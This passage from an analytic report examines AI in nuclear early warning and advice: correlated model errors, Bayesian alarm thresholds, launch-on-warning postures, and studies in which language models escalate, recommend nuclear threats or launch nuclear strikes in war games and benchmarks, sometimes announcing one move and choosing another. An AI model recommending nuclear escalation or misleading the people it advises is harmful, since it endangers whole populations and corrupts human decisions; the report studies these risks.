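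All the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers followed no sensible sequence, and different posts were receiving different numbers. A random hardware fault had produced nonsense, whereas the simulation of 1979 had shown a believable attack. Machine learning errors are more likely to resemble those of 1979, because a model's wrong answers take the same form as its right ones. AI might also have removed one of the clues, since there would have been no discrepancy between command posts if they had all received the same AI-generated picture of the situation.

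Chips can fail in any state's system, but the chip failure at NORAD could cause an alarm only because NORAD had chosen to test its lines with blank attack warnings. GAO also blamed a shortage of software checks on outgoing messages. The way the failure led to an alarm therefore depended on local design decisions. NORAD changed the message format and added checks, and any state could do the same. By 1985, however, GAO found that false events had not stopped.

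### What varies from state to state

A state's sensors largely determine whether it can catch an error like the one in 1979. More sensors help only if their data reaches people by separate routes. Even the American system met this condition only partly in 1980. The satellites and the radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles sent data straight to all four main command posts, but the other warning sensors sent theirs only to NORAD. France has no early warning system of its own, so it cannot have this failure, although it could receive a mistaken warning from an ally.

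States also differ in how many past launches they have recorded. The American satellites compared a rocket's heat with that of Soviet missiles they had observed before. A state that has watched its rival's tests for decades has far more real data for training and checking a model than one whose satellites are new. But such an archive covers single test launches, not a mass attack, and it can also mislead. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of troop training. The launches were real, but one missile's projected path was unusual enough that the Americans were unsure where it was going and convened a threat assessment conference.

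Testing and computing cost money, and even the richest nuclear state has sometimes had too little of both. The NORAD system behind the false alarms had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions. GAO found that the military had made NORAD use standard computers that were too weak for the job. As a result, NORAD had postponed 49 missile-warning requirements and used less accurate methods to track most of the 4,000 or more objects in orbit. Tracking these objects matters for missile warning because a radar can mistake one for a missile launch, as happened in October 1979 with an old rocket body close to falling out of orbit. Limited hardware still forces compromises. For example, the wildfire detection model had to fit into less than a megabyte to run on a satellite.

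SIPRI (2024) lists inadequate hardware, poor data and a weak national industrial base among the factors that limit military use of AI. These limits could lower or raise risk. A state with poor hardware may leave AI out of its warning system and so avoid AI errors, or it may install a smaller and less accurate model.

Age has a similarly mixed effect. Saltini and colleagues describe American and Russian systems that are decades old and link hundreds of sites and platforms, which their owners must modernise while keeping them running. China has a simpler system with little Cold War hardware, so it can introduce new technology faster. India and Pakistan have fewer facilities, closer to their capitals, which raises concern that a single failure could disable the whole system. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2026), the United States is moving from old analogue equipment to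 digital systems. Mixing generations of equipment can cause errors, and GAO found in 1985 that NORAD's computers and those of other commands did not process data identically. An all-new system would avoid that mismatch, but its operators would have less experience of how it fails.

These differences affect how often a failure occurs and how quickly people notice it. They don't support a ranking of the nine states, because nobody has published error rates for any of their current systems.

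### Would systems in different states fail together?

If several states built their tools on the same few models or datasets, those tools might make the same mistake at the same time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two language models picked the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one set of questions, pairs agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random guessing. Among 349 models on another set, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for guessing. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

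Later studies found the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared models from 20 providers and found little diversity among them. It suggests, as an intuition, that this is because companies have converged on similar data, designs and training methods.

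*The Oracle's Fingerprint* expresses the problem as the number of independent forecasts that the average of several models' forecasts is worth. For *k* models whose errors have an average correlation of *r*, that number is about *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). At the study's measured correlation of 0.77, three models are worth about 1.2 independent ones. The paper gives 1.3, which is the upper limit for any number of models at that correlation.

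This matters inside a single state because missile warning relies on independent checks. Suppose one model reads the satellite data, another reads the radar data, and each gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm on the same day about once in 2,700 years. If both learned from the same flawed simulation, and the radar model repeats half of the satellite model's false alarms, this will happen about once in five and a half years. These numbers are invented, but shared software could defeat dual phenomenology in this way even though the two sensors still rely on different physics. Buying the models from different companies only partly solves the problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites research in which mixing models reduced shared failures, but by less than half as much as full independence would have.

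The evidence that different states' systems would fail together is weaker. The measurements come from language models that all received the same questions. Missile-warning models in Russia and the United States would presumably train on secret national data and watch different territory, so their mistakes need not coincide. Shared errors are more likely in tools that summarise news or intelligence reports, especially if both states adapt models that anyone can download and both react to the same false report.

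Governments may also be unable to tell how closely their tools are related. Kim and colleagues found that two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the models. They could discover the overlap only because they had both sets of answers, and rival nuclear states are unlikely to share their models' answers with each other.

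## Does an AI model's advice change with the state it advises?

A language model that helps a leader's staff compare options could influence a nuclear decision without making it. Researchers have studied this by asking models to play, or to advise, the leader of a nuclear-armed state. The answers can vary with the model, the state it advises and the language it works in, and only some experiments separate these effects.

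There is no public evidence that any state lets a language model decide on nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) report that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of that decision. The seven include Russia, for which Saltini had found no comparable statement as of February 2025.

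### Games between invented states

In the first widely cited experiments, reported in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had models run invented nations. Most of the models escalated, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Even in scenarios that began neutrally, only GPT-4 did much to de-escalate. This may be because scholars of international relations have written more about how states escalate than about how they de-escalate, but the researchers did not test this.

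The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a game about a US-China crisis. The game had no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers changed with the scenario. Neither study compared the advice models would give to different nuclear-armed states.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and much longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

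At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets near the fighting, in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because of a rule that sometimes raised a player's action to a higher level to simulate an accident. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. GPT-5.2 usually went no further than moving tactical nuclear weapons forward when there was no deadline, and it lost all of those games against the other models, but with a deadline it typically went as far as threatening the enemy's cities and won three-quarters of its games.

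Payne based the two states loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has better technology, 1,944 warheads and a cautious president. State Beta has a larger army, 347 warheads and an erratic, risk-taking premier. Critics could object that these profiles prompted the models to act out the Cold War. Payne replies that each model played both states and kept its own style in both, and that the three models behaved very differently when given the same profiles.

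This reply shows that the choice of model mattered whichever state it played, but not that the state made no difference. Payne calls Gemini "The Madman", partly because it described its own unpredictability as a tool. But every model that played Beta received a profile describing its leader as unpredictable, and Gemini used the profile's phrase "intuitive with bravado" to describe itself. One remark that Payne quotes to illustrate Gemini's approach came from Claude when it was playing Beta. Some of what looks like a model's personality may therefore come from the description of the state.

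The rules also encouraged escalation, because the side that took the more extreme action gained territory. The rate of nuclear use in these games is therefore a poor guide to what the same models would advise where escalation is not rewarded.

### The same crisis with nine different names

Jensen and colleagues put the names of real states into otherwise identical crises. Of the 151 scenarios in their benchmark, 76 are about how far a nuclear-armed state should escalate. In one, an enemy's conventional strikes have destroyed half of the state's nuclear arsenal. The model must choose between no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use.

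The researchers tested four models from American companies (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick) and four from Chinese ones (DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, GLM-4.7 and Qwen3-235B). They asked each model every question five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers. The table gives the share of answers to the escalation scenarios that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use.

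| State advised | Average of all models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| North Korea | 31.1% | 13.8% (Claude) | 55.0% (GLM) |
| Pakistan | 19.9% | 8.9% (ERNIE) | 34.6% (GLM) |
| Russia | 16.9% | 10.8% (Llama) | 28.1% (GLM) |
| France | 16.8% | 9.0% (ERNIE) | 26.6% (GLM) |
| United Kingdom | 13.8% | 8.5% (ERNIE) | 22.4% (GLM) |
| China | 12.3% | 6.4% (ERNIE) | 19.6% (GLM) |
| India | 11.2% | 6.0% (ERNIE) | 16.3% (GLM) |
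| Israel | 11.2% | 7.1% (Claude) | 18.0% (DeepSeek) |
| United States | 9.6% | 5.5% (Llama) | 12.6% (GLM) |

Almost all of these answers were threats. Each model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers, and Claude never did. The state's name still clearly affected the answers. When the researchers compared questions that differed only in the state advised, all eight models' answers differed by more than chance could plausibly explain.

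North Korea accounts for much of the spread between states. Without it, the state averages lie within about 10 percentage points of one another. The models differ more, ranging from 8 per cent of answers for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. For most of the nine states, the choice of model could therefore matter at least as much as which state the question names.

Jensen and colleagues do not call the differences in advice between states a bias, because that would require a neutral standard for comparison. Different advice may even be sound. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, so an adviser who knew its doctrine might suggest a nuclear threat sooner. In a small follow-up test, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

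Doctrine does not explain the whole ranking, however. China and India have declared that they will not use nuclear weapons first. The United States has not, yet it received the fewest nuclear recommendations. This difference could be justified, since strong conventional forces give the United States other ways to respond. It could also come from an American view of which countries are dangerous, which the model learned from its training text. The benchmark results are consistent with either explanation.

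Which states get the most aggressive advice also depends on the question. Israel is near the bottom of the table, but the models advised it to refuse to cooperate with an arms control agreement 81 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the United States. They also recommended the most forceful action against another country's nuclear programme in 22 per cent of answers for Israel, and in about 9 per cent or fewer for each of the other eight states. Israel has bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria, so the models may be reflecting its history.

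An earlier test by much the same team, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, found a different pattern. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, gave seven older models 400 general foreign policy scenarios and compared the advice for five major powers. When the choice was simply whether to use force, three of the models recommended it to the United States and Britain more than half the time, but no model did so for China, India or Russia. The results were similar when the researchers used only scenarios that all five countries shared.

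The United States received some of the most forceful advice in the 2025 test and the least nuclear advice in the 2026 test. Both results could be right, because a state with a powerful conventional military has less need for nuclear threats. But the models and scenarios also changed between the tests. The 2026 country figures for escalation include only nuclear choices, so they don't show whether the United States was still more likely to get advice to use conventional force.

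### Chinese and American models

The evidence does not show a simple divide between Chinese and American models. In the nuclear benchmark, the two models that recommended nuclear options most often, GLM and DeepSeek, are both Chinese, but so is ERNIE, which recommended them least often. The four American models were in between, at 10 to 15 per cent. Jensen and colleagues decline to attribute the differences to country of origin, because the models also differ in size, release date and safety training. Size alone may matter a good deal. In the 2025 benchmark, the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models from the American company Meta recommended force considerably more often than the larger one.

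The country figures show no general tendency for models to favour force for their home country or restraint for its rival. All four Chinese models recommended nuclear options more often for China than for the United States, but so did three of the four American models, all except Gemini. The researchers did not test this comparison separately, and some of the gaps are small.

The models probably agree because these companies all train on much of the same public text, which may also help explain the shared errors that Kim and colleagues measured. If so, a government that replaced an American model with its own might not get an independent picture of its rivals. However, every question in the benchmark was in English, and a Chinese command post would presumably work in Chinese.

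### The language of the question

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested whether language changes a model's advice. Nine models advised an invented state, Alpha, in the last round of a game against a neighbour with no nuclear weapons. A nuclear launch guaranteed victory, and the neighbour could not retaliate. Alpha was losing in one version, level in another and already winning in the third. Each model answered each version 30 times in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. The instructions did not mention civilians or morality.

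The table shows how often some of the models launched.

| Model and Alpha's position | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, winning | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, level | 93% | 17% | 90% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, losing | 90% | 43% | 57% | 57% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1, winning | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, winning | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |

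The Claude models were much more restrained in Japanese, and so was Gemini Pro when Alpha was already winning. The other five models were no more restrained in Japanese. Four of them launched at least 83 per cent of the time in every language and position: GPT-5.2, the French model Mistral Large 3, and two Chinese models, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2. This is further evidence that the models' behaviour does not divide simply by country of origin.

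In a second experiment, Touchent varied the language of the question and told Claude Sonnet which language to reason in, using the version where Alpha was winning. With an English question, Sonnet launched 93 per cent of the time when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. With a Japanese question, the figures were 80 and 7 per cent. The language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the question. The instruction itself also had a large effect, since Sonnet had launched only 40 per cent of the time in English without it.

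Touchent suggests that Japanese writing links nuclear weapons with human suffering, and that models learn this association. Sonnet's answers support this, since they mentioned moral or human consequences more often in Japanese than in English. But the explanation is speculative, because Touchent chose the list of moral words after reading the answers, and the Japanese name for Hiroshima appeared only once in 8,646 pieces of reasoning.

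The translation might also explain the effect, because Claude Opus translated the questions and its model family showed the strongest effect. Touchent replies that the effect also appeared in Gemini, which had no part in the translation. The second experiment is stronger evidence against this explanation, because reasoning in Japanese reduced launches even when the question was in the original English.

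Japan has no nuclear weapons, so the main result does not describe the advice any nuclear-armed government would get. The French results are more relevant. When Alpha was winning, using French cut Claude Sonnet's launch rate from 40 per cent to zero but raised Gemini Pro's from 53 per cent to 100. Touchent did not test Russian, Chinese, Hindi, Urdu, Hebrew or Korean, but the results show that a model's behaviour in English can be a poor guide to its behaviour in another language.

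### From an experiment to a real adviser

Three of these studies tested GPT-5.2, with very different results. It used tactical nuclear weapons or went further in 64 per cent of its games in Payne's study, and launched at least 93 per cent of the time in Touchent's. In the escalation scenarios of Jensen and colleagues, it recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 answers. These figures do not measure quite the same thing, since a game gives a model many chances to use a weapon. The incentives also differed. Payne's rules rewarded escalation, and Touchent told the models that their leaders expected them to win and that the enemy could not strike back, while the benchmark from Jensen and colleagues had no score to maximise.

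Comparing the 2024 games with the 2026 studies therefore cannot establish whether newer models are more cautious. The later studies did use newer models, as well as real states' names and repeated questions, and the repetition showed that a model's advice could be unstable. In the nuclear benchmark, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option on some attempts and a non-nuclear one on others. A staff officer who asked such a question only once would not know that the answer could change.

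The experiments also measure how a model represents a state, not how the state would behave. The benchmark asked what North Korea should do, so the 31 per cent figure does not predict how often its leader would make a nuclear threat in a crisis. An analyst who used the same model to play North Korea in a war game could easily mistake its advice for a prediction, and might expect nuclear threats that the real government would never make. Payne thinks such simulations can be valuable for studying strategy, but only if researchers check them against what they know of human reasoning. Neither Touchent nor Jensen and colleagues had human answers to compare with the models', but Jensen and colleagues propose collecting experts' answers to the same scenarios next.

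An AI adviser in actual use would also work differently from a model answering multiple-choice questions. It might have secret documents, special training and its own instructions, and its users could ask follow-up questions or ignore it. For this reason, Jensen and colleagues recommend testing the complete system separately. In a small sample, they let models reject the listed options. Models did so 14 times in the arms control scenarios, and each time they proposed cooperating on certain conditions, which the original questions had not allowed.

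The state's name affected the advice of all eight models in the benchmark, which came from American and Chinese companies, so any government that uses a similar model should expect a similar effect. On average, the models recommended nuclear options about twice as often for Pakistan as for the United States, and GLM did so nearly three times as often. A model that seemed cautious in an American test could give Pakistan considerably riskier advice. Pakistan would need to test the model repeatedly, with Pakistan named in the question and in the languages its staff would use.

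## Why can the same false alarm be harmless in one state and dangerous in another?

A false alarm does little harm if officers quickly recognise it as false, or if their government never meant to fire before missiles landed. It could start a nuclear war if leaders believe it and think they would lose their own missiles by waiting. The outcome depends largely on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm and on the state's nuclear posture.

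### How much an alarm proves

An illustrative detector gives one reading a day and catches 99 per cent of attacks. On a day with no attack, it has a 0.01 per cent chance of giving a false alarm, or about one false alarm every 27 years.

In quiet times, the chance of an attack on any one day might be 1 in 10 million. Over 10 million such days, there would be about 1,000 false alarms and about one attack, which the detector would almost certainly catch. An alarm would therefore mean only about a 0.1 per cent chance of attack. In a severe crisis, the daily chance might rise to 1 in 1,000. Over a million such days, there would be about 100 false alarms and 1,000 attacks, of which the detector would catch 990. The same alarm would then mean about a 91 per cent chance of attack.

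Bayes' theorem gives the exact figures. If *p* is the chance of attack before the alarm, which statisticians call the prior probability, the chance after the alarm is

0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.0001(1 − *p*)).

The detector is the same in both cases, and only *p* has changed. Officers cannot read *p* off the detector, so they must estimate it from intelligence and what they know of the political situation.

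In an anecdote in *Man and Machine* (2013), moon echoes set off a level 5 alarm in October 1960, indicating a 99.9 per cent likelihood of attack. But the Soviet leader was in New York at the time, so a Soviet attack on the United States was very unlikely. With the illustrative detector, an alarm would justify the 99.9 per cent figure only if the chance of attack before the alarm was already about 9 per cent.

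A crisis can also make the detector less accurate. Messmer (2025) points out in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that there is little data from nuclear crises to train it on. If the false alarm rate rose from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent in the crisis, the chance that an alarm meant a real attack would fall from 91 per cent to about 50.

### Where to set the alarm

Many detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the score that triggers the alarm. A lower threshold misses fewer attacks but causes more false alarms. Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, modelled a similar choice for an intelligence analyst who can warn a leader now or wait for more evidence. In their model, a warning that comes too late counts as a failure, so the right time to warn depends on how long the leader's response takes. If the response would work just as well without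 warning, the analyst can wait.

A simpler rule leaves out time. Sound the alarm when

likelihood ratio > ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false positive ÷ cost of a false negative).

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a reading is during an attack than without one. For the illustrative detector's alarm, it is 99 per cent divided by 0.01 per cent, or 9,900. The rule comes from comparing two expected losses. The expected loss from acting on a warning is the harm of a false positive multiplied by the chance that there is no attack, and the expected loss from ignoring it is the harm of a false negative multiplied by the chance that there is one. Acting makes sense when the expected loss from ignoring the warning is larger.

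The harm from a false alarm depends on what people do in response. Calling a conference does little harm, so officers can reasonably do it on weak evidence, as American officers did thousands of times in 1979 and 1980. Firing a nuclear missile by mistake could kill millions of people.

Suppose two states must each decide whether to launch when the detector raises an alarm. One has most of its weapons on submarines at sea and could retaliate after any attack, so it treats a mistaken launch as 100 times worse than failing to launch during a real attack. The other has all its missiles in silos and could lose nearly all of them by waiting, so it treats the two mistakes as equally bad. The table shows the likelihood ratio each would need before launching.

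| State | Quiet times (*p* = 1 in 10 million) | Crisis (*p* = 1 in 1,000) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Submarine state | about 1 billion | about 100,000 |
| Silo state | about 10 million | about 1,000 |

An alarm with a likelihood ratio of 9,900 is not enough to make either state fire in quiet times. In the crisis, the silo state would fire on the same alarm while the submarine state would wait, so if the alarm was false, only the silo state would have started a nuclear war.

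One might doubt that any government should treat those two mistakes as equally bad. Launching on a true warning only lets the state use missiles it would otherwise lose; it does not stop the incoming warheads. The usual defence of being ready to launch on warning is that a state known to be able to fire in time is less likely to be attacked. The rule cannot settle this argument, because it takes *p* as given, and the argument is about whether readiness to fire changes *p*. Readiness might lower *p* by deterring a planned attack, or raise it if the rival came to fear an accidental launch and decided to strike first.

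A state's nuclear posture affects both how many false alarms it has and how its leaders respond. A state that fears losing its force has a reason to set a lower alarm threshold on the same detector, which produces more false alarms, and its leaders have more reason to act on each one. Different thresholds can also make sense within one country, as in the American instruction on regional warnings that the Nautilus Institute studied.

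A state can also change the consequences of an error without changing the software. Saalman describes a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing that argued AI need not make nuclear deterrence unstable and gave the example of silos built to withstand a first strike. If more missiles would survive, failing to launch on warning would do the state less damage, and its leaders could wait for stronger evidence.

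*Out of the Loop Again* notes that a missed attack may make an enemy's first strike more likely to succeed, so software that misses fewer attacks could also strengthen deterrence. Clearer data could reduce missed attacks without adding false alarms, but merely lowering the threshold for an alarm will add them.

### Which states could fire before impact?

To launch on warning, a state needs sensors that can detect an incoming attack, missiles that are ready to fire, and enough time to decide and send the order. Acton wrote in *Is It a Nuke?* (2020) that only the United States and Russia could begin a nuclear response before an enemy's weapons exploded. If so, a false report of incoming missiles could not have caused a mistaken launch on warning in any of the other seven nuclear-armed states. China has since been building the ability to launch on warning.

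| State | Missile-warning sensors | Land-based nuclear missiles | Missile submarines | Launch before impact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Satellites and radars | Silos | Yes | Yes |
| Russia | Satellites and radars | Silos and mobile launchers | Yes | Yes |
| China | Satellites and radars | Silos and mobile launchers | Yes | Developing the ability |
| United Kingdom | A radar linked to the US system | None | Yes | Not as of 2020 |
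| France | No system of its own | None | Yes | Not as of 2020 |
| India | Radars | Mobile launchers | A few | Not as of 2020 |
| Pakistan | Radars | Mobile launchers | None | Not as of 2020 |

A land-based missile would take up to half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, but one launched from a submarine near the coast would arrive much sooner. Both countries have silos that an enemy could target, so a convincing false alarm could pressure either president to launch quickly. Both also have submarines, which *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes as generally able to survive a first strike, though that could change if AI made them easier to track. So neither country would expect to lose all its weapons by waiting. Russia would probably lose a larger share than the United States because it keeps more of its long-range warheads on land, although its mobile launchers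 are harder to hit than silos.

Britain and France have much less reason to fire early, because neither has land-based nuclear missiles and each tries to keep at least one missile submarine hidden at sea at all times. The British government has said that its patrolling submarine is normally at several days' notice to fire. A ten-minute false alarm would be over long before that submarine was ready. The alarm could still do some harm if, for example, an ally passed on a mistaken warning, ministers raised the alert level, and a rival noticed.

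China's position is changing. The US Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) assesses that China probably made progress in 2024 towards early warning counterstrike, its term for a capability similar to launch on warning. China's infrared satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. That would leave roughly 25 minutes to respond to a missile fired from the United States. In December 2024, Chinese forces launched several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as such a counterstrike would require.

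The same document estimates that China has loaded more than 100 silos with missiles, very probably for this purpose. Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, says that analysts at the Federation of American Scientists have not found enough evidence in commercial satellite images to confirm this, but that the Pentagon may have other sources, such as spies or intercepted signals. Even loaded silos would not prove that China could fire nuclear weapons from them within minutes, because many of the missiles may not have warheads. Kristensen and Korda estimated that China had only 34 deployed warheads in January 2026.

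China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first would not prevent a launch on a false warning, because commanders who believed the warning would think the other side had already fired.

AI can also change a state's posture. SIPRI warns that fear of falling behind in AI may push a nuclear-armed state towards launch on warning. That would make the state's existing false alarms more dangerous, even if its own warning system used no AI.

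### India, Pakistan and the stray missile

India and Pakistan are too close together for launch on warning to be practical. Over short distances, a ballistic missile's flight takes roughly √(2*d*/*g*), where *d* is the distance and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For the 690 kilometres between Islamabad and New Delhi, that is a little over six minutes. Even with early-warning satellites that gave warning as quickly as China's, a command centre would have two or three minutes left to check the alert, reach a leader, get a decision and fire.

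Short flight times therefore make one kind of accident less likely, but others remain possible. Acton argues that the greater danger may come before any launch, when one side misjudges whether the other's aircraft or missiles carry nuclear weapons. Such a mistake can last for days, and it can affect states that could never launch on warning. In 1973 the United States wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was sending nuclear warheads to Egypt, which helped cause an American nuclear alert. In 2017 North Korea described an exercise with American B-1B bombers as a nuclear bombing drill, although those aircraft had lost their nuclear role in 1994. Image-recognition software could make the same mistake about an aircraft or missile, and the error could matter in any of the nine states.

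On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile into Pakistan. Pakistan's military said the missile was unarmed. It flew more than 100 kilometres over Pakistani territory in under four minutes and came down near Mian Channu, damaging property but killing nobody. India acknowledged the launch two days later and blamed a technical malfunction during routine maintenance. That August it dismissed three air force officers after an inquiry found they had not followed procedures.

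The accident did not involve AI, but it shows that an accurate sensor may not reveal why a missile was launched. The Pakistani radar operators who tracked the missile were right that it was coming, but they would have been wrong to conclude that India had started a war. A second sensor would only have confirmed that the missile was real. Satellites might not have helped much even with that, because cruise missiles give off far less heat than ballistic missiles, as Richter and Tom (2026) explain in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, a study of Chinese warning systems.

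The danger was limited because the countries were not in a crisis and a single missile was an unlikely way for India to begin a war. Pakistan is also thought to keep almost all its warheads in storage, so it could not easily have responded with a nuclear weapon before the missile landed. Once it had landed, anyone at the site could see that there had been no nuclear explosion.

The same accident would have been far more dangerous in May 2025, when India and Pakistan attacked each other with missiles over four days. A stray missile would then have looked like part of the fighting. A model that received only radar data would have given the same assessment on both dates, because the missile's speed and path would have been the same. To tell the two situations apart, it would have needed information about the crisis, or a person who had that information.

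### What a second sensor adds

Under dual phenomenology, a satellite and a radar must both confirm an attack. If each is as accurate as the illustrative detector and their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm on the same day only once in 100 million days. In quiet times, an alarm from both means about a 91 per cent chance of attack, compared with 0.1 per cent for a single alarm.

Most of this benefit disappears if the sensors share even a few errors. The next table assumes quiet times, when the prior chance of attack is 1 in 10 million.

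| Share of the satellite's false alarms that the radar repeats | Both give a false alarm | Chance of attack when both sound |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.01% (independent errors) | 1 day in 100 million | 91% |
| 1% | 1 day in 1 million | 9% |
| 10% | 1 day in 100,000 | 1% |
| 100% | 1 day in 10,000 | 0.1% |

If the radar repeats one in ten of the satellite's false alarms, then when both sound an alarm, the chance of attack is only about 1 per cent. An officer who believed the errors were independent would put it at 91 per cent. Shared training data could cause this mistake.

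Dual phenomenology makes missed attacks more likely, even when the sensors' errors are independent. Two sensors that must agree will miss about 2 per cent of attacks, compared with 1 per cent for either sensor alone. If an alarm from either were enough, they would miss only about one attack in 10,000, but they would give twice as many false alarms as a single sensor. Requiring agreement also delays the warning, because a satellite can see a rocket soon after lift-off, while a radar cannot detect the missile until it comes into view. A state that worries most about missing an attack therefore has some reason to dislike the rule.

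Sensor fusion seems to avoid this choice, because software can weigh all the data and produce one assessment. According to Richter and Tom, it can reduce the effect of noise in any one sensor, speed up detection, and keep working if a sensor fails. In principle, it can use all the evidence. If the readings are independent, the software can multiply their likelihood ratios, which is how two alarms with ratios of 9,900 each produce the 91 per cent figure above.

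Richter and Tom warn that officers may no longer be able to trace the result to separate sensors. Under time pressure, they may accept a single high-confidence result instead of checking whether two physically different systems agree. In the illustrative figures, two independent alarms in quiet times mean a 91 per cent chance of attack, and so does one alarm in a crisis. If the software takes the crisis into account and displays only "91 per cent", the officer cannot tell whether one sensor or two reported missiles.

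The ability to keep working after a sensor fails could have a similar effect. It is useful in a war, when an enemy may have destroyed a radar, but it also lets the software report an attack based on only one kind of sensor. Engineers could avoid the problem by showing each sensor's assessment next to the combined one and requiring both kinds of sensor to agree before a launch. Officers could then use the combined assessment as advice while keeping the two separate checks.

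### Does China set its alarm lower?

For decades China had a small nuclear force and reason to fear losing it in a first strike. Under the threshold rule, it should therefore worry more than the United States about missing a real attack. The public evidence fits this prediction but does not show how China sets its warning system.

The best-known evidence is *Fear of False Negatives* (Saalman, 2018), a preliminary review of 904 Chinese-language writings on AI and autonomy. According to Richter and Tom's summary, the Chinese authors, unlike American military analysts, were mainly concerned with preventing false negatives.

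That comparison is between technical writers in one country and military analysts in another. Engineers often work on improving detection, whatever their country's nuclear posture, so part of the contrast may come from their jobs. The Chinese sources also varied widely, and included an academy for armoured forces, a tactical weapons division and a fibre-optics laboratory, as well as the National Defense University. Counting these writers' concerns doesn't directly measure the concerns of the people who run missile warning.

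The term "false negative" also had a wide meaning. Asked about it in *Lora Saalman on How Artificial Intelligence Will Impact China's Nuclear Strategy* (Gady, 2018), Saalman described a fear of failing to anticipate an attack and respond quickly enough, including an attack that used a new technology. China could respond to that fear without making its alarm more sensitive, for example by building better satellites, faster communications or missiles that are harder to destroy. Saalman also said that Chinese planners recognise the danger of a false positive caused by false information entering their systems, and that this is partly why they are interested in quantum encryption.

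Richter and Tom think that China probably lacks a dual phenomenology requirement for missile warning, and that it hopes to control false alarms with better technology instead of rules that would slow a counterstrike. A 2020 Chinese military textbook, *The Science of Military Strategy*, emphasises rapid response but says very little about false alarms. In 2025 the director of a Rocket Force research office received official praise for removing security measures that had slowed command and control. Chinese military researchers have also published methods, some using neural networks, for recognising ballistic missiles by combining data from several sensors.

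Korda draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the Pentagon's account of the same system. The Pentagon says China's large radars can probably corroborate alerts from its satellites. If so, Korda writes, China seems to be developing a warning system much like those of the United States and Russia, which both rely on dual phenomenology, meaning they check alerts with two different types of sensor.

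The disagreement is partly about what the Pentagon's statement means. It says that the radars can confirm a satellite warning, but dual phenomenology is a rule requiring that confirmation. China could have both kinds of sensor and still let its leaders fire when only one reports an attack. The technical papers do not establish that China has such a requirement either. Richter and Tom acknowledge that fusion is compatible with one, and that nobody outside the system can judge with high confidence whether it exists. The praise for the research director is even weaker evidence, because the measures he removed may have had nothing to do with false alarms.

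There is also clear evidence that Chinese specialists worry about false alarms. In 2019, researchers linked to the Air Force Early Warning Academy published a study of what causes them in infrared warning satellites, and in 2020 they published a review of ways to suppress them. In 2021, three other researchers proposed combining several scans and looking for the target at the position predicted from earlier ones. This helps because a real missile follows a plausible path, while random noise usually does not.

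Others have discussed the political danger. An article in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated nuclear retaliation. Zhou Bo, a retired senior colonel, argued in 2024 that false alarms would become more likely if the major powers put their nuclear forces on higher readiness. Richter and Tom read this as indirect criticism of China's own plans. But they find few specific proposals for political safeguards, and infer that the armed forces prefer technical ones.

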